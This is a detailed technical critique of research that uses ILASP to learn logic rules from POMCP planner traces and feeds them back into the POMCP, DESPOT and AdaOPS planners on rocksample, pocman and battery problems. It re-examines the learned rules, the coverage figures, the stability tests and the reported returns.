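The restriction limits the rules when the atoms don't record an action, although the paper calls it reasonable and not limiting. For example, after one "good" and one "bad" reading of equal reliability, the belief returns to 50%, and the atoms are the same as before the two checks.

### Learning preferences

An ordinary rule may allow several versions of an action when the planner chose only one. Meli and colleagues run ILASP a second time to learn which version the planner preferred. In step 1, the rule for checking allows both rocks. They give ILASP one example in which the rover checks rock 1 and another in which it checks rock 2, in the same context, and specify that the first is preferable. ILASP accounts for the preference with a weak constraint:

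```
:~ check(R), dist(R,D). [D@1, R, D]
```

The weight is the distance D, so checking the nearer rock adds less to the total. This only ranks the rocks against each other. Given this constraint and the choice rule above, a solver that minimises the total weight would check no rock, because that gives a total of 0, while checking rock 1 gives a total of 1. Something else has to ensure that the solver picks a rock.

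### The training runs

For each domain, POMCP produced 1,000 traces with 32,768 simulations per decision and no hand-written rules. Meli and colleagues kept only the traces with an above-average discounted return:

| | Rocksample | Pocman |
|---|---|---|
| Training problem | 12 × 12 grid, 4 rocks | 10 × 10 maze, 2 ghosts |
| Time to record 1,000 traces | About 12 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Traces kept | 492 | 460 |
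| Examples | 8,487 for each action | 43,055 |
| Maximum rule length | 8 atoms | 6 atoms |
| Candidate rules | About 29,500 | About 21,000 |
| Learning time | About 6 minutes | About 48 seconds |

Pocman had five times as many examples but took about an eighth of the time. It needed rules for only one kind of action, `move(C)`, and no weak constraints, so the complexity of the rules seems to matter more here than the amount of data.

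Keeping the above-average traces is simple and requires no knowledge of the domain, but it selects for luck as well as good decisions. The number of good rocks and their positions vary randomly between rocksample runs. A rover that starts near three good rocks will probably beat the average even if it plays badly, whereas one with four bad rocks can't earn much more than the exit reward. Comparing several runs on the same layout would better separate luck from good decisions, but would take more planning time.

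### The rocksample rules

ILASP learned these rules from the 492 rocksample traces:

```
east  :- delta_x(R,D), D >= 1, target(R).
north :- delta_y(R,D), D >= 1, target(R).
west  :- delta_x(R,D), D <= -1, target(R).
south :- delta_y(R,D), D <= -1, target(R).
```

0 {target(R) : not sampled(R), dist(R,D), D <= 1;
   target(R) : not sampled(R), guess(R,V), 70 <= V <= 80} M.
:~ dist(R,D), target(R).  [D@1, R, D]
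:~ guess(R,V), target(R). [-V@2, R, V]

check(R)  :- guess(R,V), V <= 50, target(R), not sampled(R).
check(R)  :- dist(R,D), D <= 0, guess(R,V), V <= 80, not sampled(R).
sample(R) :- dist(R,D), D <= 0, guess(R,V), V >= 90,
             target(R), not sampled(R).

exit :- num_sampled(N), N >= 25, not sampled(R), guess(R,V), V <= 40.
exit :- num_sampled(N), N >= 25, not sampled(R), dist(R,D), 5 <= D <= 8.
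```

The first four rules move the rover towards its target. A rock can be a target if the rover has not sampled it and it is either at most one cell away or good with a probability of 70% to 80%. M is the number of rocks.

Suppose a rock three cells east of the rover has a 70% chance of being good. The rock qualifies as a target, so the rules suggest moving east until the rover reaches it. They then suggest checking the rock, because 70% is below the 80% limit. If the check raises that chance to 90% or more, they suggest sampling the rock.

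The 90% cut-off is close to optimal. In standard rocksample, the sensor makes no errors at distance zero. A rover standing on a rock that is good with probability $p$ can sample it at once, for an expected reward of $20p - 10$, or check it first, which delays the reward by a step but avoids sampling a bad rock. With a discount factor of 0.95, checking first is better when $p$ is below about 95% if there is nothing left to earn afterwards, and below about 91% if the rest of the run is worth another 10. Few experts would guess this number. ILASP found it without this calculation because POMCP's decisions already reflected it.

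The meaning of the cut-offs depends on the feature map. If probabilities are rounded down to steps of ten, `V <= 80` includes everything below 90%, so the rules always suggest either checking or sampling a rock under the rover. If probabilities are in single percentage points, as Meli and colleagues specify for rocksample, neither rule applies between 81% and 89%, even though their text is the same.

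The rules also have gaps that are easy to miss when reading them one at a time. At the start of a run, every rock has a 50% chance of being good and is usually more than one cell away, so no rock qualifies as a target. No rule suggests an action, and POMCP has to work out the first long-distance checks without help. A rock two or more cells away also stops being a target if its probability of being good reaches 90%, although Meli and colleagues describe the rules as favouring rocks at 70% or above. This upper limit may exist because the rover was seldom that sure of a distant rock in training, since its sensor is less reliable at long range.

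The exit rules apply more widely than they seem to, because a variable such as R in the body of a rule means "some rock". On a grid with four rocks, once the rover has sampled one, a single poor rock anywhere is enough for the rules to suggest leaving, even if the rover is next to another rock that is almost certainly good. The upper limit in `5 <= D <= 8` is probably an accident of the training data, because a rock 15 cells away is a better reason to leave than one 6 cells away.

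The two weak constraints rank the possible targets by distance and by probability. Both papers put distance first, but under the usual ASP convention the higher priority level takes precedence, which would put probability first. For example, if one target is one cell away with a probability of 70% and another is six cells away with a probability of 80%, the nearer target would rank first under the papers' reading but second under the usual convention.

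### The pocman and battery rules

For pocman, ILASP could use the probability of food or a ghost within a given distance in each direction, and whether there was a wall. It learned a single rule:

```
move(C) :- not wall(C), ghost(C,D,V), V <= 50, D <= 6.
```

Meli and colleagues take this to mean that the agent should move in direction C if there is no wall and the probability of a ghost within six cells is at most 50%. This resembles the first half of the hand-written advice for pocman, which is to move where no ghost or wall is in sight and to avoid changing direction. The rule does not mention food, although the agent earns its reward by eating. It will often allow two or three directions at once, and then gives the planner little help in choosing between them.

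The rule is even weaker when read literally, because the variable D means "some distance up to six". If the feature map supplies an atom for every distance, a low probability of a ghost in the adjacent cell satisfies the rule, no matter how likely a ghost is further along.

A similar problem affects the battery domain. From about 29,600 examples and 4,700 candidate rules, Mazzi and colleagues learned this rule for checking the battery, along with one for recharging and one for advancing:

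```
check :- V >= 20, L <= 4, guess(L,V).
```

They read it as advice to check when there is at least a 20% chance that the charge is at level 4 or lower. But they define `guess(L,V)` as the probability that the charge is *at least* L. The charge is always at least 0, so `guess(0,100)` is always true and the rule always suggests checking. Their reading makes sense if `guess(L,V)` is the probability that the charge is *at most* L, so the definition may be a misprint. We can't tell from the rule alone, because its text is the same under both definitions. The rule for advancing also applies at every step, as Mazzi and colleagues point out, because the next station or the goal is never more than four steps away.

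### An inconsistency in the coverage figures

Meli and colleagues attach a percentage to each learned rule and later use it to set how strongly the rule influences the planner. They define this percentage in their description of the method as the share of examples covered, but in the rocksample results they call it the share *not* covered, and give 57% for east, 65% for north, south and sample, 73% for west, 84% for exit and 85% for check. For pocman they report 98% and call it a confidence level.

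The percentages more likely measure the examples a rule covers than those it fails on. In the three-step example, the rules for sampling and moving north fit every example, and both receive 100%. The method also gives more weight to rules with higher percentages, which would make little sense if those rules failed most often. Mazzi and colleagues, who learned nearly the same rules from a similar number of examples, report that their rules cover more than 73% overall. The seven rocksample figures average 71%, which roughly matches that result if they measure coverage, whereas average coverage would be only 29% if they measure failures.

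It's unclear which examples the percentages count. A rocksample run takes about 17 steps and has four rocks, so the rover samples in at most about a quarter of its steps. A hypothesis with no sampling rule would correctly suggest nothing in the other steps and so cover at least 76% of the examples, yet the reported figure for sampling is 65%. The pocman figure is also puzzling, because each example excludes the three directions the agent did not take. The learned rule often allows more than one direction, so it should fail many of the examples under the strict definition. The code that Meli and colleagues released could resolve both questions. Until someone checks it, the percentages are a poor guide to how faithfully the rules describe POMCP's decisions.

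### Do the rules change with less data?

If the rules describe something stable about the planner, they should not depend heavily on which traces ILASP happens to receive. Meli and colleagues tested this by learning the rocksample rules again from random subsets of the 1,000 traces. They measured how far each new rule was from the rule learned from all the data:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{|F_1 \cup F_2| - |F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

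where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of conditions in the two rules. Suppose a subset gives a rule for moving south with the conditions `target(R)`, `delta_y(R,D)` and `D == -2`. The rule from the full data has `D <= -1` in place of the last condition. The two rules have four different conditions between them and share two, so the distance is 50%.

The averages fell from 41% with a fifth of the traces to zero with four fifths. Some entries in the published table don't match the rules that the paper prints in its appendix, however. For instance, the table gives a distance of 0% for south at 60% of the traces, but the printed rule is the one just described, which is 50% away. Recalculating the entries for north and south from the printed rules changes two of the averages:

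| Share of traces used | Reported average distance | With north and south recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 34% |
| 40% | 34% | 34% |
| 60% | 17% | 24% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

On these figures, the rules' overall distance changes little between 20% and 40% of the traces. The rules settle only at 80%, as Mazzi and colleagues also found.

Some rules were much more stable than others. The rules for sampling and moving west were the same in every subset, and so was the pocman rule. The exit rule changed the most. With 20% or 60% of the traces, it became the simple "leave once a quarter of the rocks are sampled" from the earlier example of a wrong rule. With 40%, ILASP learned this:

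```
exit :- num_sampled(N), N >= 25, guess(R,V), V >= 80, not sampled(R).
```

It suggests leaving when some unsampled rock is probably *good*, almost the opposite of the full-data rule, which looks for an unsampled rock that is probably bad. Yet its distance from the full-data rules is 67%, compared with 82% for the simpler version. The measure counts matching conditions and ignores what they mean, so a small distance does not guarantee similar advice. (Poorer traces can also change the meaning: with only 1,024 simulations per decision, ILASP chose targets by distance and ignored their probability of being good.)

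The agreement at 80% is also weaker evidence than it seems. The smaller set is part of the full set, so ILASP learned from mostly the same examples both times, and Meli and colleagues report only one subset of each size. Learning from two separate halves of the traces would be a harder test, because the rules could then agree only if the same pattern appeared in both halves.

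## Putting the rules into the search

A learned rule suggests an action, such as `north`, but POMCP chooses actions by their average returns and visit counts, or at random in rollouts. Mazzi and colleagues use their rules only inside the tree. Meli and colleagues also use rules in rollouts and, in DESPOT, to define the default policy. In each case, the program turns the belief into atoms, finds the actions the rules suggest and converts those suggestions into numbers that affect the search.

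The 2 × 2 grid with two rocks is small enough to follow this by hand. The rules learned there suggest checking the nearest rock with a probability of at most 50%, moving north towards a rock with a probability of at least 80%, and sampling any rock the rover stands on. The rule for checking covers 66% of its examples, and the other two cover all of theirs.

### A head start in UCT

In UCT, an action's average return $V(ha)$ and count $N(ha)$ normally start at zero. When the rules suggest an action, Mazzi and colleagues start its average at $c$, the exploration constant, and its count at 10. The planner then treats the action as if ten simulations had already given good results. They chose 10 by trial and note that the best number depends on the domain.

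Real simulations gradually outweigh the ten imaginary ones. After $n$ real simulations with an average return of $m$, the stored average is

$$V(ha) = \frac{10c + nm}{10 + n}$$

If $c$ is 10 and the real simulations average 2, the estimate starts at 10, falls to 2.8 after 90 simulations and reaches 2.08 after 990.

A wrong suggestion can still decide the action if the planner stops early. Suppose the rules suggest an action worth 2 and the only alternative is worth 5, with $c$ again at 10 and every simulation returning these values. The planner has to simulate the suggested action 17 times before that action's average drops below 5. Because it also keeps trying the alternative, this takes a little over 40 simulations in total. If it stopped before then, it would execute the suggested action. Over the first 100 simulations, the suggested action gets about 29, compared with 16 without the head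 start. With a budget of 32,768 simulations, these extra simulations hardly matter at the root.

A correct suggestion makes less difference in this example. If the suggested action is the one worth 5, it gets about 86 of the first 100 simulations instead of 84, since UCT soon finds the better of two actions anyway. The head start should help more when there are many actions or when returns vary widely, because one unlucky simulation can't make a suggested action look bad.

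The starting value also depends on the scale of the rewards, since Silver and Veness set $c$ by the spread of returns in trial runs. The method needs $c$ to be at least about as large as a good return, which it is when the lowest return is near zero or negative. But if every trial returned between 40 and 50, $c$ would be only 10. A suggested action would then start with ten imaginary results far worse than any real one, which would make the search less likely to choose it.

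The search gives every suggested action the same initial advantage, regardless of its rules' coverage. If the rules suggest three directions in pocman, any ranking among the three has to come from the simulations.

### Old beliefs inside the tree

The planner has its current belief at the root, but it also applies the rules at deeper nodes, which represent possible futures. At those nodes, Meli and colleagues update the observable atoms, such as the rover's distance from each rock, and keep the root's values for atoms about hidden facts.

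Suppose both rocks on the small grid are at 50% and the planner simulates checking rock 1, which returns a "good" reading. The belief should now be 80%, and the rules should suggest moving north. But the atom is still `guess(1,50)`, so the rule for moving north does not apply and the rules suggest checking rock 1 again. If the planner tries north anyway, the distance atom changes to `dist(1,0)`, and the rules suggest sampling because the sampling rule depends only on distance.

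The rules from the 12 × 12 grid also require a probability of at least 90% that a rock is good before the rover samples it. If the rover stands on a rock at 80%, the rules suggest checking it. A simulated "good" reading at distance zero is certain to be right, but the rules still suggest another check after it instead of taking the sample. The planner has to find the best continuation without guidance from the rules.

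A correct update would be difficult because of how POMCP builds its tree. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) explains that POMCP avoids computationally heavy belief updates by creating a node for each history instead of each belief. When a simulation first reaches a node, the planner has only one state for it. A rock is either good or bad in that state, so the atom would be `guess(1,100)` or `guess(1,0)`, and the planner would be applying the rules to information the rover doesn't have. With more computation, a planner could estimate the belief once many simulations had passed through the node, or carry a group of particles along, as the heuristic for the Wumpus problem does.

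Mazzi and colleagues describe a slightly different approach, which computes only the observable atoms below the root and adds the belief atoms when a node becomes the new root after a real action and observation. As described, a rule with `guess` in its body suggests nothing below the root. Their planner would suggest neither the pointless second check nor many useful actions there.

The simulated returns remain correct in both versions because the simulator uses the state in the particle, not the atoms. The branch for a "good" reading contains mostly simulations in which the rock is good, so sampling it has a high average return there. Meli and colleagues also point out that the planner updates its belief and reapplies the rules before each real action. This corrects the next suggestion, but the decision to check depends on the actions planned for after the reading, and the rules guide those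 actions poorly.

The approximation should cause more trouble in pocman than in rocksample. Rocks keep their value, so the old belief becomes wrong only after a simulated check or sample. Ghosts move at every step, and after ten simulated moves the rules still use the probabilities of where the ghosts were at the start. Meli and colleagues accept that the approximation may hurt in fast-changing environments, but conclude from their experiments that it has no significant effect on POMCP. Those experiments compare planners with and without rules, not old beliefs with updated ones, so they can't show how much better the rules would work with a correct belief.

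### Weighted rollouts

When a simulation leaves the stored tree, Meli and colleagues choose each further action at random, with weights that depend on the rules. Action $a_i$ has the weight

$$\rho_i = \begin{cases} cov_i & \text{if the rules suggest } a_i \\ \min_j cov_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $cov_i$ is the coverage of the rule for that action and $\min_j cov_j$ is the lowest coverage of any rule. Dividing each weight by the sum of all of them gives the probabilities.

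The small grid has seven actions: four moves, two checks and one for sampling. When rock 1 is at 80% and the rover is still one cell south of it, the rules suggest `north` and `check(2)`. North has a weight of 1.00. The other six actions have a weight of 0.66, including `check(2)`, because the rule for checking has the lowest coverage. The probability of moving north is therefore

$$\frac{1.00}{1.00 + 6 \times 0.66} = \frac{1.00}{4.96} \approx 20\%$$

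and each of the others has a probability of $0.66/4.96$, or about 13%. Meli and colleagues print 16% and 12% instead, which add up to only 88% over seven actions. Their figures would be exactly right for eight actions and a lowest coverage of 75%, so they may come from an earlier version of the example.

The next table gives the probabilities for all three steps of the example, with DESPOT's for comparison.

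| Step | Suggested actions | POMCP rollout, calculated | POMCP rollout, as printed | DESPOT default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `check(1)` | 14% for every action | 12% for every action | `check(1)` 100% |
| 2 | `north`, `check(2)` | `north` 20%, others 13% | `north` 16%, others 12% | `north` 60%, `check(2)` 40% |
| 3 | `sample(1)`, `check(2)` | `sample(1)` 20%, others 13% | `sample(1)` 16%, others 12% | `sample(1)` 60%, `check(2)` 40% |

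In the POMCP rollout, the action whose rule has the lowest coverage gets the same weight whether or not the rules suggest it in step 1. In the full rocksample problem, that action is moving east, with a reported coverage of 57%. Checking has the highest coverage, at 85%. With four rocks and ten actions, a suggested check has a probability of about 14%, compared with 9.5% for an action that the rules do not suggest. With twenty rocks, these probabilities fall to 5.6% and 3.8%.

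If the reported percentages are failures instead of coverage, the order reverses. East would have the highest coverage, at 43%, and checking the lowest, at 15%. A suggestion to go east would then raise the probability of going east to about 24%, and a suggestion to check would have no effect.

Pocman has only one rule, for `move(C)`, with a coverage of 98%. The formula therefore gives all four directions a weight of 0.98, including those the rule does not suggest, so the rollouts are as random as before. This may partly explain why the rules made no clear difference to POMCP in pocman.

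Meli and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in rocksample to the rollouts. That is surprising for such small changes in probability, even when they apply at every step of a rollout. The program may use stronger weights than the published formula.

### A default policy for DESPOT

DESPOT has no random rollouts of this kind and no UCT formula, so Meli and colleagues use the rules to define the default policy from which it computes its lower bound. At each belief node, they compute the atoms, find the actions the rules suggest and choose one at random, weighted by coverage. Actions the rules do not suggest have a weight of zero.

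In step 2 of the example, only `north` and `check(2)` have positive weights. The probability of `north` is $1.00/1.66$, or about 60%, and `check(2)` has the remaining 40%. Both match the printed figures.

The zero weights help because a better default policy raises the lower bound. Suppose the upper bound at the root is 20. If the default policy always moves east and its return is 8, the gap is 12. A default based on good rules might return 14, which reduces the gap to 6 before the search adds any branches. Mixing in actions that the rules do not suggest would usually lower this return and widen the gap.

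A bad rule gives a lower bound that is valid, because the agent could follow the rule and earn that return, but too low to be of much use. The search then has to do more work to close the gap, and it may return a poor plan if time runs out. The zero weights affect only the default policy that the planner uses where the tree ends, so DESPOT's tree still branches on every action.

When no rule applies, as is usual at the start of a rocksample run, every weight is zero and the formula gives no probabilities. Meli and colleagues do not specify a fallback, though always moving east would be an obvious choice.

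The rules play no part in the upper bound, which comes from the rewards. For pocman, Meli and colleagues calculate it for a given state as

$$u(s) = \sum_i \gamma^{1+d_i} R_i + \gamma^{1+\max_i d_i} R_{end}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to pellet $i$, $R_i$ is the reward for eating it and $R_{end}$ is the reward for clearing the maze. This is optimistic because it measures every distance from the agent's current cell, as if the agent could go to all the pellets at once, and it ignores the ghosts. With pellets two and five cells away, a discount factor of 0.95 and a clearing reward of 100, the bound is about 75. Their description of pocman gives 1,000 for clearing the maze, however. If the simulator pays 1,000, a bound calculated with 100 could be too low, and DESPOT might wrongly ignore good branches.

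### What the convergence guarantee covers

Mazzi and colleagues argue that a head start of ten imaginary simulations does not stop POMCP from reaching the optimal policy, because the planner can in principle run infinitely many real ones. This guarantee assumes a precise belief and, as defined in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (2016), requires the simulations to grow in depth as well as in number.

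UCT's bonus for an action grows without limit while the planner doesn't choose it. The bonus eventually exceeds any difference between the averages, so the planner tries the action again, however low its average is and however large a finite head start the others have. Every action therefore gets infinitely many simulations in the limit, and the share of imaginary simulations in its average, $10/(10+n)$, shrinks to zero.

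The rest of the argument works up from the bottom of the tree. At the last step before discounting makes further rewards negligible, the averages approach the true expected rewards. One step earlier, the planner increasingly follows the best continuation, so the averages approach the value of acting optimally from that point on. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) uses this induction for a version of POMCP whose rewards can depend on the belief. Its proof also relies on the planner selecting every action infinitely often.

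*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a convergence rate for another version, in which a robot helps a person whose goals it must infer. The average error there shrinks in proportion to $\log N(h)/N(h)$. The error from the ten imaginary simulations of an action shrinks in proportion to one over the action's count, which is faster than that rate if the action gets a steady share of the simulations. Outdated belief atoms don't change the argument either, because they can only give the wrong action a finite initial advantage.

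For the rollouts, Meli and colleagues rely on the non-zero weights, which leave some chance of choosing every action. This is sufficient, but the limit would be the same even if the rollout policy never tried some actions. The planner needs one rollout for each node it adds, and with finitely many actions and observations, the tree has finitely many nodes up to the depth at which rewards become negligible. Once the tree is complete to that depth, new simulations no longer depend on rollouts, and their results eventually outweigh the old ones.

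Weights that control exploration inside the tree must be non-zero. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) describes a planner that uses such weights in settings with other agents. The planner uses a probability for each action throughout the search, and its convergence theorem requires every probability to be above zero. The Verona planners avoid this condition because their rules change only the starting numbers, not the exploration bonus.

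That theorem covers values of $c$ above $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{max}$ is the highest reward for a single step, and these values can be far from practical settings. In rocksample the threshold is $10/0.05$, or 200. A head start tied to such a large $c$ would last much longer. For the action with real returns of 2, the estimate would take about 24,700 simulations to fall to 2.08, instead of 990.

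None of this guarantees a good decision after a fixed number of simulations. With ten actions there are 10,000 possible sequences of four actions, so 32,768 simulations would give each sequence about three if the planner spread them evenly. UCT concentrates on the promising sequences, but many nodes at that depth have fewer real simulations than the ten imaginary ones. POMCP backs up only the returns of real simulations, but the imaginary returns still affect which futures the planner simulates, and therefore its value estimate for the action at the root.

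The non-zero rollout weights matter much more in this practical case. When Meli and colleagues gave POMCP bad rules, it did far worse with the other rollout weights set to zero than with non-zero weights, although both versions would converge in the limit. They also acknowledge that POMCP can need many more simulations when the rules are bad, and that the convergence guarantee doesn't help when the planner has few simulations or the grid is large.

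The argument doesn't apply to DESPOT. It has no exploration bonus that keeps bringing the planner back to neglected actions, and it normally works with a fixed set of scenarios. Its estimates approach the true values only as the number of scenarios grows, so with a fixed set, even unlimited time produces only the best plan for those scenarios. Within a normal time limit, DESPOT depends on its two bounds, and if the upper bound is uninformative, bad rules leave it with little to guide the search.

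## Testing whether the rules help

The convergence guarantee does not cover how well POMCP chooses after a fixed number of simulations, so Mazzi and colleagues measured this in 2023 and Meli and colleagues did so again in 2024. Both groups of experiments ran the planner on randomly generated problems and compared the average discounted return with and without learned rules. The results depend heavily on what the planner does when it has no rules, and the two papers chose different baselines:

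| Version of POMCP | Inside the tree | In rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, no learned rules | Ordinary UCT | Hand-written advice |
| 2023, learned rules | Learned rules | Hand-written advice |
| 2024, plain | Ordinary UCT | Random actions |
| 2024, UCT only | Learned rules | Random actions |
| 2024, full guidance | Learned rules | Learned rules |
| 2024, hand-written | Hand-written advice | Hand-written advice |

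Returns from the 2023 and 2024 papers are not comparable, for two reasons. The 2023 rocksample experiments used hand-written rollouts, which only a footnote in the 2024 paper discloses. The 2024 experiments also spread the rocks over the grid, because two good rocks side by side make a problem easier.

### The 2023 tests

In the battery domain, Mazzi and colleagues first kept the 35-step path from training and varied the number of simulations per decision from 256 to 32,768, with 50 random problems for each number. The rules made no significant difference, probably, they think, because the agent has only three actions and the planner therefore has few branches to explore. They then fixed the number of simulations at 32,768 and lengthened the path. At 75 steps, the rules raised the average return by up to 20%.

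The agent's gain on long paths may not come from learning when to recharge. The planner has no estimate of the battery's charge below the root, so only the rule for advancing applies there. The rules therefore send simulations further along the path, where a flat battery affects the returns, and this alone might explain the gain.

In the rocksample training setup, a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks, the rules made little difference with up to 2,048 simulations but improved the return by 15–20% with 32,768. On a 24 × 24 grid, also with four rocks and 32,768 simulations, they almost doubled the return.

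These rules helped only when the planner had many simulations, which is surprising because a head start in UCT should matter most when it has few. Mazzi and colleagues suggest that more particles give a more precise belief, which the rules' cut-offs need. But even 256 particles usually estimate a 50% probability to within about three percentage points. The hand-written rollouts may also explain the result. With few simulations the tree is shallow, so most of each simulated return comes from the rollout, which was the same with and without learned rules. As the tree deepens, the learned rules influence more of each simulation.

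The published curve for rocksample also dips at 16,384 simulations because the 50 problems for that setting happened to contain fewer good rocks. With four rocks per problem, chance typically shifts the average number of good rocks by about 0.14, which changes the average return by up to 1.4 points. If both planners faced the same 50 problems, as the description suggests, this shift affects both and matters less for the comparison.

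These experiments called an ASP solver at every node of the tree, which slowed planning. A decision took 5.53 seconds with rules and 1.88 without, and a whole run took 27 seconds instead of 18. (The reported 125,000 solver calls per run, at 0.3 milliseconds each, would take 37.5 seconds, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) Writing the same rules directly into the planner's code cut the average run to 20 seconds. Even with the solver, POMCP with rules and 4,096 simulations finished a run in about 2.5 seconds and earned more than POMCP did with 32,768 simulations and no rules. Meli and colleagues wrote their rules in C++ and didn't use a solver during planning.

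Mazzi and colleagues also learned rules from worse decisions, taking one set from runs with below-average returns and another from runs with only 2,048 simulations per decision. These rules lowered the return by less than 14% on average on grids smaller than 18 × 18, but raised it by about 50% at 24 × 24. If rules from below-average runs help this much on large grids, some of the benefit probably comes from simple advice that could be learned from any reasonable run, such as heading for the next rock instead of wandering.

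### Rocksample with guided rollouts

The 2024 experiments test the rules more thoroughly, because the plain planner has no domain knowledge. In the training set-up, with 50 runs for each number of simulations, full guidance earned significantly more reward than both plain POMCP and the version with rules only in UCT. It needed 1,024 simulations to match plain POMCP with 32,768, so a decision took about 0.1 seconds instead of about 1 second. On these figures, each simulation takes about three times as long with the rules, but the planner needs 32 times fewer.

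With eight rocks on the same grid, full guidance again needed 1,024 simulations to match 32,768 unguided ones, taking about 0.2 seconds per decision instead of 1.1. Each guided simulation took about six times as long as an unguided one, roughly double the ratio with fewer rocks, because there were more rocks to turn into atoms and test against the rules.

Meli and colleagues conclude that the rollouts account for most of the gain. Their comparison supports this, but none of the versions uses learned rules only in the rollouts. The rules might work best when used in both the tree and the rollouts, with the tree finding a promising route and the rollouts following it far enough to reach the reward. The experiments also don't explain how the small weights in the published rollout formula could have such a large effect.

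Hand-written advice did slightly better than learned rules in the training set-up and took less time. It uses simple counts of past readings, while the learned rules need features of the whole belief. It can also limit how often the rover checks a rock, which the learned rules can't. For a small problem with an expert available, these results give no reason to learn the rules.

On larger grids with 32,768 simulations, full guidance performed nearly as well as hand-written advice and clearly beat plain POMCP, with the largest difference on the 24 × 24 grid. It kept most of this advantage with 8,192 simulations. With 2,048, it did about as well as plain POMCP when there were four rocks and slightly worse when there were eight.

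### Twenty rocks

The hardest rocksample problem has 20 rocks on a 20 × 20 grid, which gives the rover 26 actions and an average run of 67 steps. The rules still came from problems with four rocks. Meli and colleagues ran this problem with three planners, POMCP, DESPOT and AdaOPS, a more recent extension of DESPOT for large problems:

| Planner | Measure | No rules | Learned rules | Hand-written advice |
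|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | Return | 9.83 ± 0.75 | 13.99 ± 0.81 | 16.32 ± 0.71 |
| POMCP | Seconds per step | Not given | 15.84 | 34.29 |
| DESPOT, uninformed upper bound | Return | Not given | 10.18 ± 0.89 | 12.81 ± 0.57 |
| DESPOT, uninformed upper bound | Seconds per step | Not given | 1.43 | 2.22 |
| AdaOPS, uninformed upper bound | Return | 0.03 ± 0.54 | 10.81 ± 8.30 | Not tested |

In POMCP, learned rules raised the return by 42% and closed about two thirds of the gap between plain POMCP and hand-written advice. They also took less than half as long per step as the hand-written advice, the reverse of the result on the small grid. Meli and colleagues attribute this to the much larger number of possible observations. At 67 steps, a run would take about 18 minutes with learned rules and 38 with hand-written advice. But a robot usually has a fixed time per move, and the paper does not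 report the return for hand-written advice limited to the 16 seconds per step that learned rules take.

The paper labels the ± figures standard deviations, which measure how much single runs differ. Returns on this problem should vary by several points from run to run, because the number and positions of the good rocks change, and the 8.30 for AdaOPS fits that. The figures below 1 for POMCP and DESPOT are more likely standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average and are about seven times smaller for 50 runs. Under either reading, the gain from learned rules in POMCP is too large to be chance. The learned rules score 2.33 points below hand-written advice, but that result is less certain, because the gap is only about twice the standard error of that difference if the figures are standard errors.

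The large gain from adding rules to AdaOPS is measured against an extremely weak baseline. A rover that starts at the left edge and only drives east leaves after 20 moves with a discounted return of about 3.8, whereas AdaOPS without rules earned almost nothing. If its default policy was to move east, as in the DESPOT experiments, the search did worse than the policy it fell back on. When AdaOPS had an informed upper bound, learned rules brought no benefit on this problem.

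### DESPOT and pocman

DESPOT shows the same dependence on the upper bound. The uninformed bound is the return from earning the highest possible reward at every step forever, rather than an estimate of what the agent could earn if it saw the state. In rocksample, this is $10/(1-0.95) = 200$ for every belief. A rover next to a good rock has the same bound as one in an empty corner, so the bound gives the search almost no direction. The default policy then has to supply most of the information about which branches are worthwhile.

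On the larger rocksample grids with four or eight rocks, DESPOT did best with the informed upper bound. Learned rules were about as good as hand-written advice with either the informed or the uninformed bound. With the uninformed bound, a default policy of always moving east did significantly worse than both, especially at 24 × 24. The informed bound isn't always available. In the 20-rock problem, computing it used up the test machine's memory. Learned rules are most useful to DESPOT in such cases.

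Pocman produced the sharpest contrast between planners. In POMCP, the learned rule made no significant difference to the return in the training maze, in a larger maze with four ghosts, or in that maze with more aggressive ghosts and less food. In DESPOT, it made a very large difference:

| Default policy | Upper bound | 10 × 10, standard | 17 × 19, standard | 10 × 10, harder | 17 × 19, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
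| Learned rule | Informed | 55.64 | 70.00 | 17.56 | 10.63 |
| Hand-written advice | Informed | 52.37 | 72.56 | 12.98 | 16.30 |
| Learned rule | Uninformed | 53.42 | 64.91 | 11.15 | 13.28 |
| Hand-written advice | Uninformed | 51.52 | 71.31 | 14.88 | 14.67 |
| Single fixed action | Uninformed | 2.67 | −8.63 | 9.29 | −4.84 |

The 10 × 10 maze has two ghosts and the 17 × 19 maze has four. In the standard setting, half of the open cells hold food and a nearby ghost gives chase 75% of the time. In the harder setting, a fifth of the cells hold food and nearby ghosts always give chase.

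Part of the difference between the planners comes from how they use the rule. The published weights leave POMCP's pocman rollouts random, so the rule can influence only UCT, and with just four actions, UCT tries all of them often. Hand-written advice did not help POMCP either, which suggests that this version of pocman leaves little to gain. Silver and Veness found that such advice helped in the original game, but they reported undiscounted returns. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 14 steps account for half of the total weight, and a reward of 1,000 for clearing the maze at step 73 adds only about 25 to the return. Playing well late in a run therefore has little effect on the discounted return.

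DESPOT's default policy gives all the weight to the suggested directions, so the rule completely replaces the baseline's behaviour. That baseline is again very weak. Meli and colleagues don't specify which action it repeats in pocman, but an agent that keeps moving in one direction soon hits a wall and incurs a penalty of 100. The learned rule forbids moving into walls. The paper doesn't test a default policy of random moves that avoid walls, which would have shown how much of the jump from 2.67 to 53.42 comes from the rule's information about ghosts. It also doesn't combine the fixed action with the informed upper bound, so the table can't show whether the rule is still needed in pocman when the bound is good.

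In the harder setting of the small maze, the results don't clearly support Meli and colleagues' claim that the learned rule was always significantly better than the uninformed baseline. The figures are 11.15 ± 3.17 for the learned rule and 9.29 ± 4.33 for the baseline. If the ± values are standard errors, the difference is about a third of its own standard error.

The learned rule also seems to transfer slightly less well to a larger maze than the hand-written advice. In the maze size used for training, it scored higher in three of the four comparisons. In the larger maze, it scored lower in all four, by more than 5 points with the informed bound in the harder setting. The hand-written advice also tells the agent to avoid changing direction, which may matter more over longer distances.

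DESPOT's planning times are harder to interpret. In pocman they all lie between 1.07 and 1.42 seconds per step. Ye and colleagues gave DESPOT one second per step in their experiments, and a similar limit here would explain why the times are close together. If a planner stops at a fixed time limit, its planning time can't fall by much.

### What happens when the rules are poor

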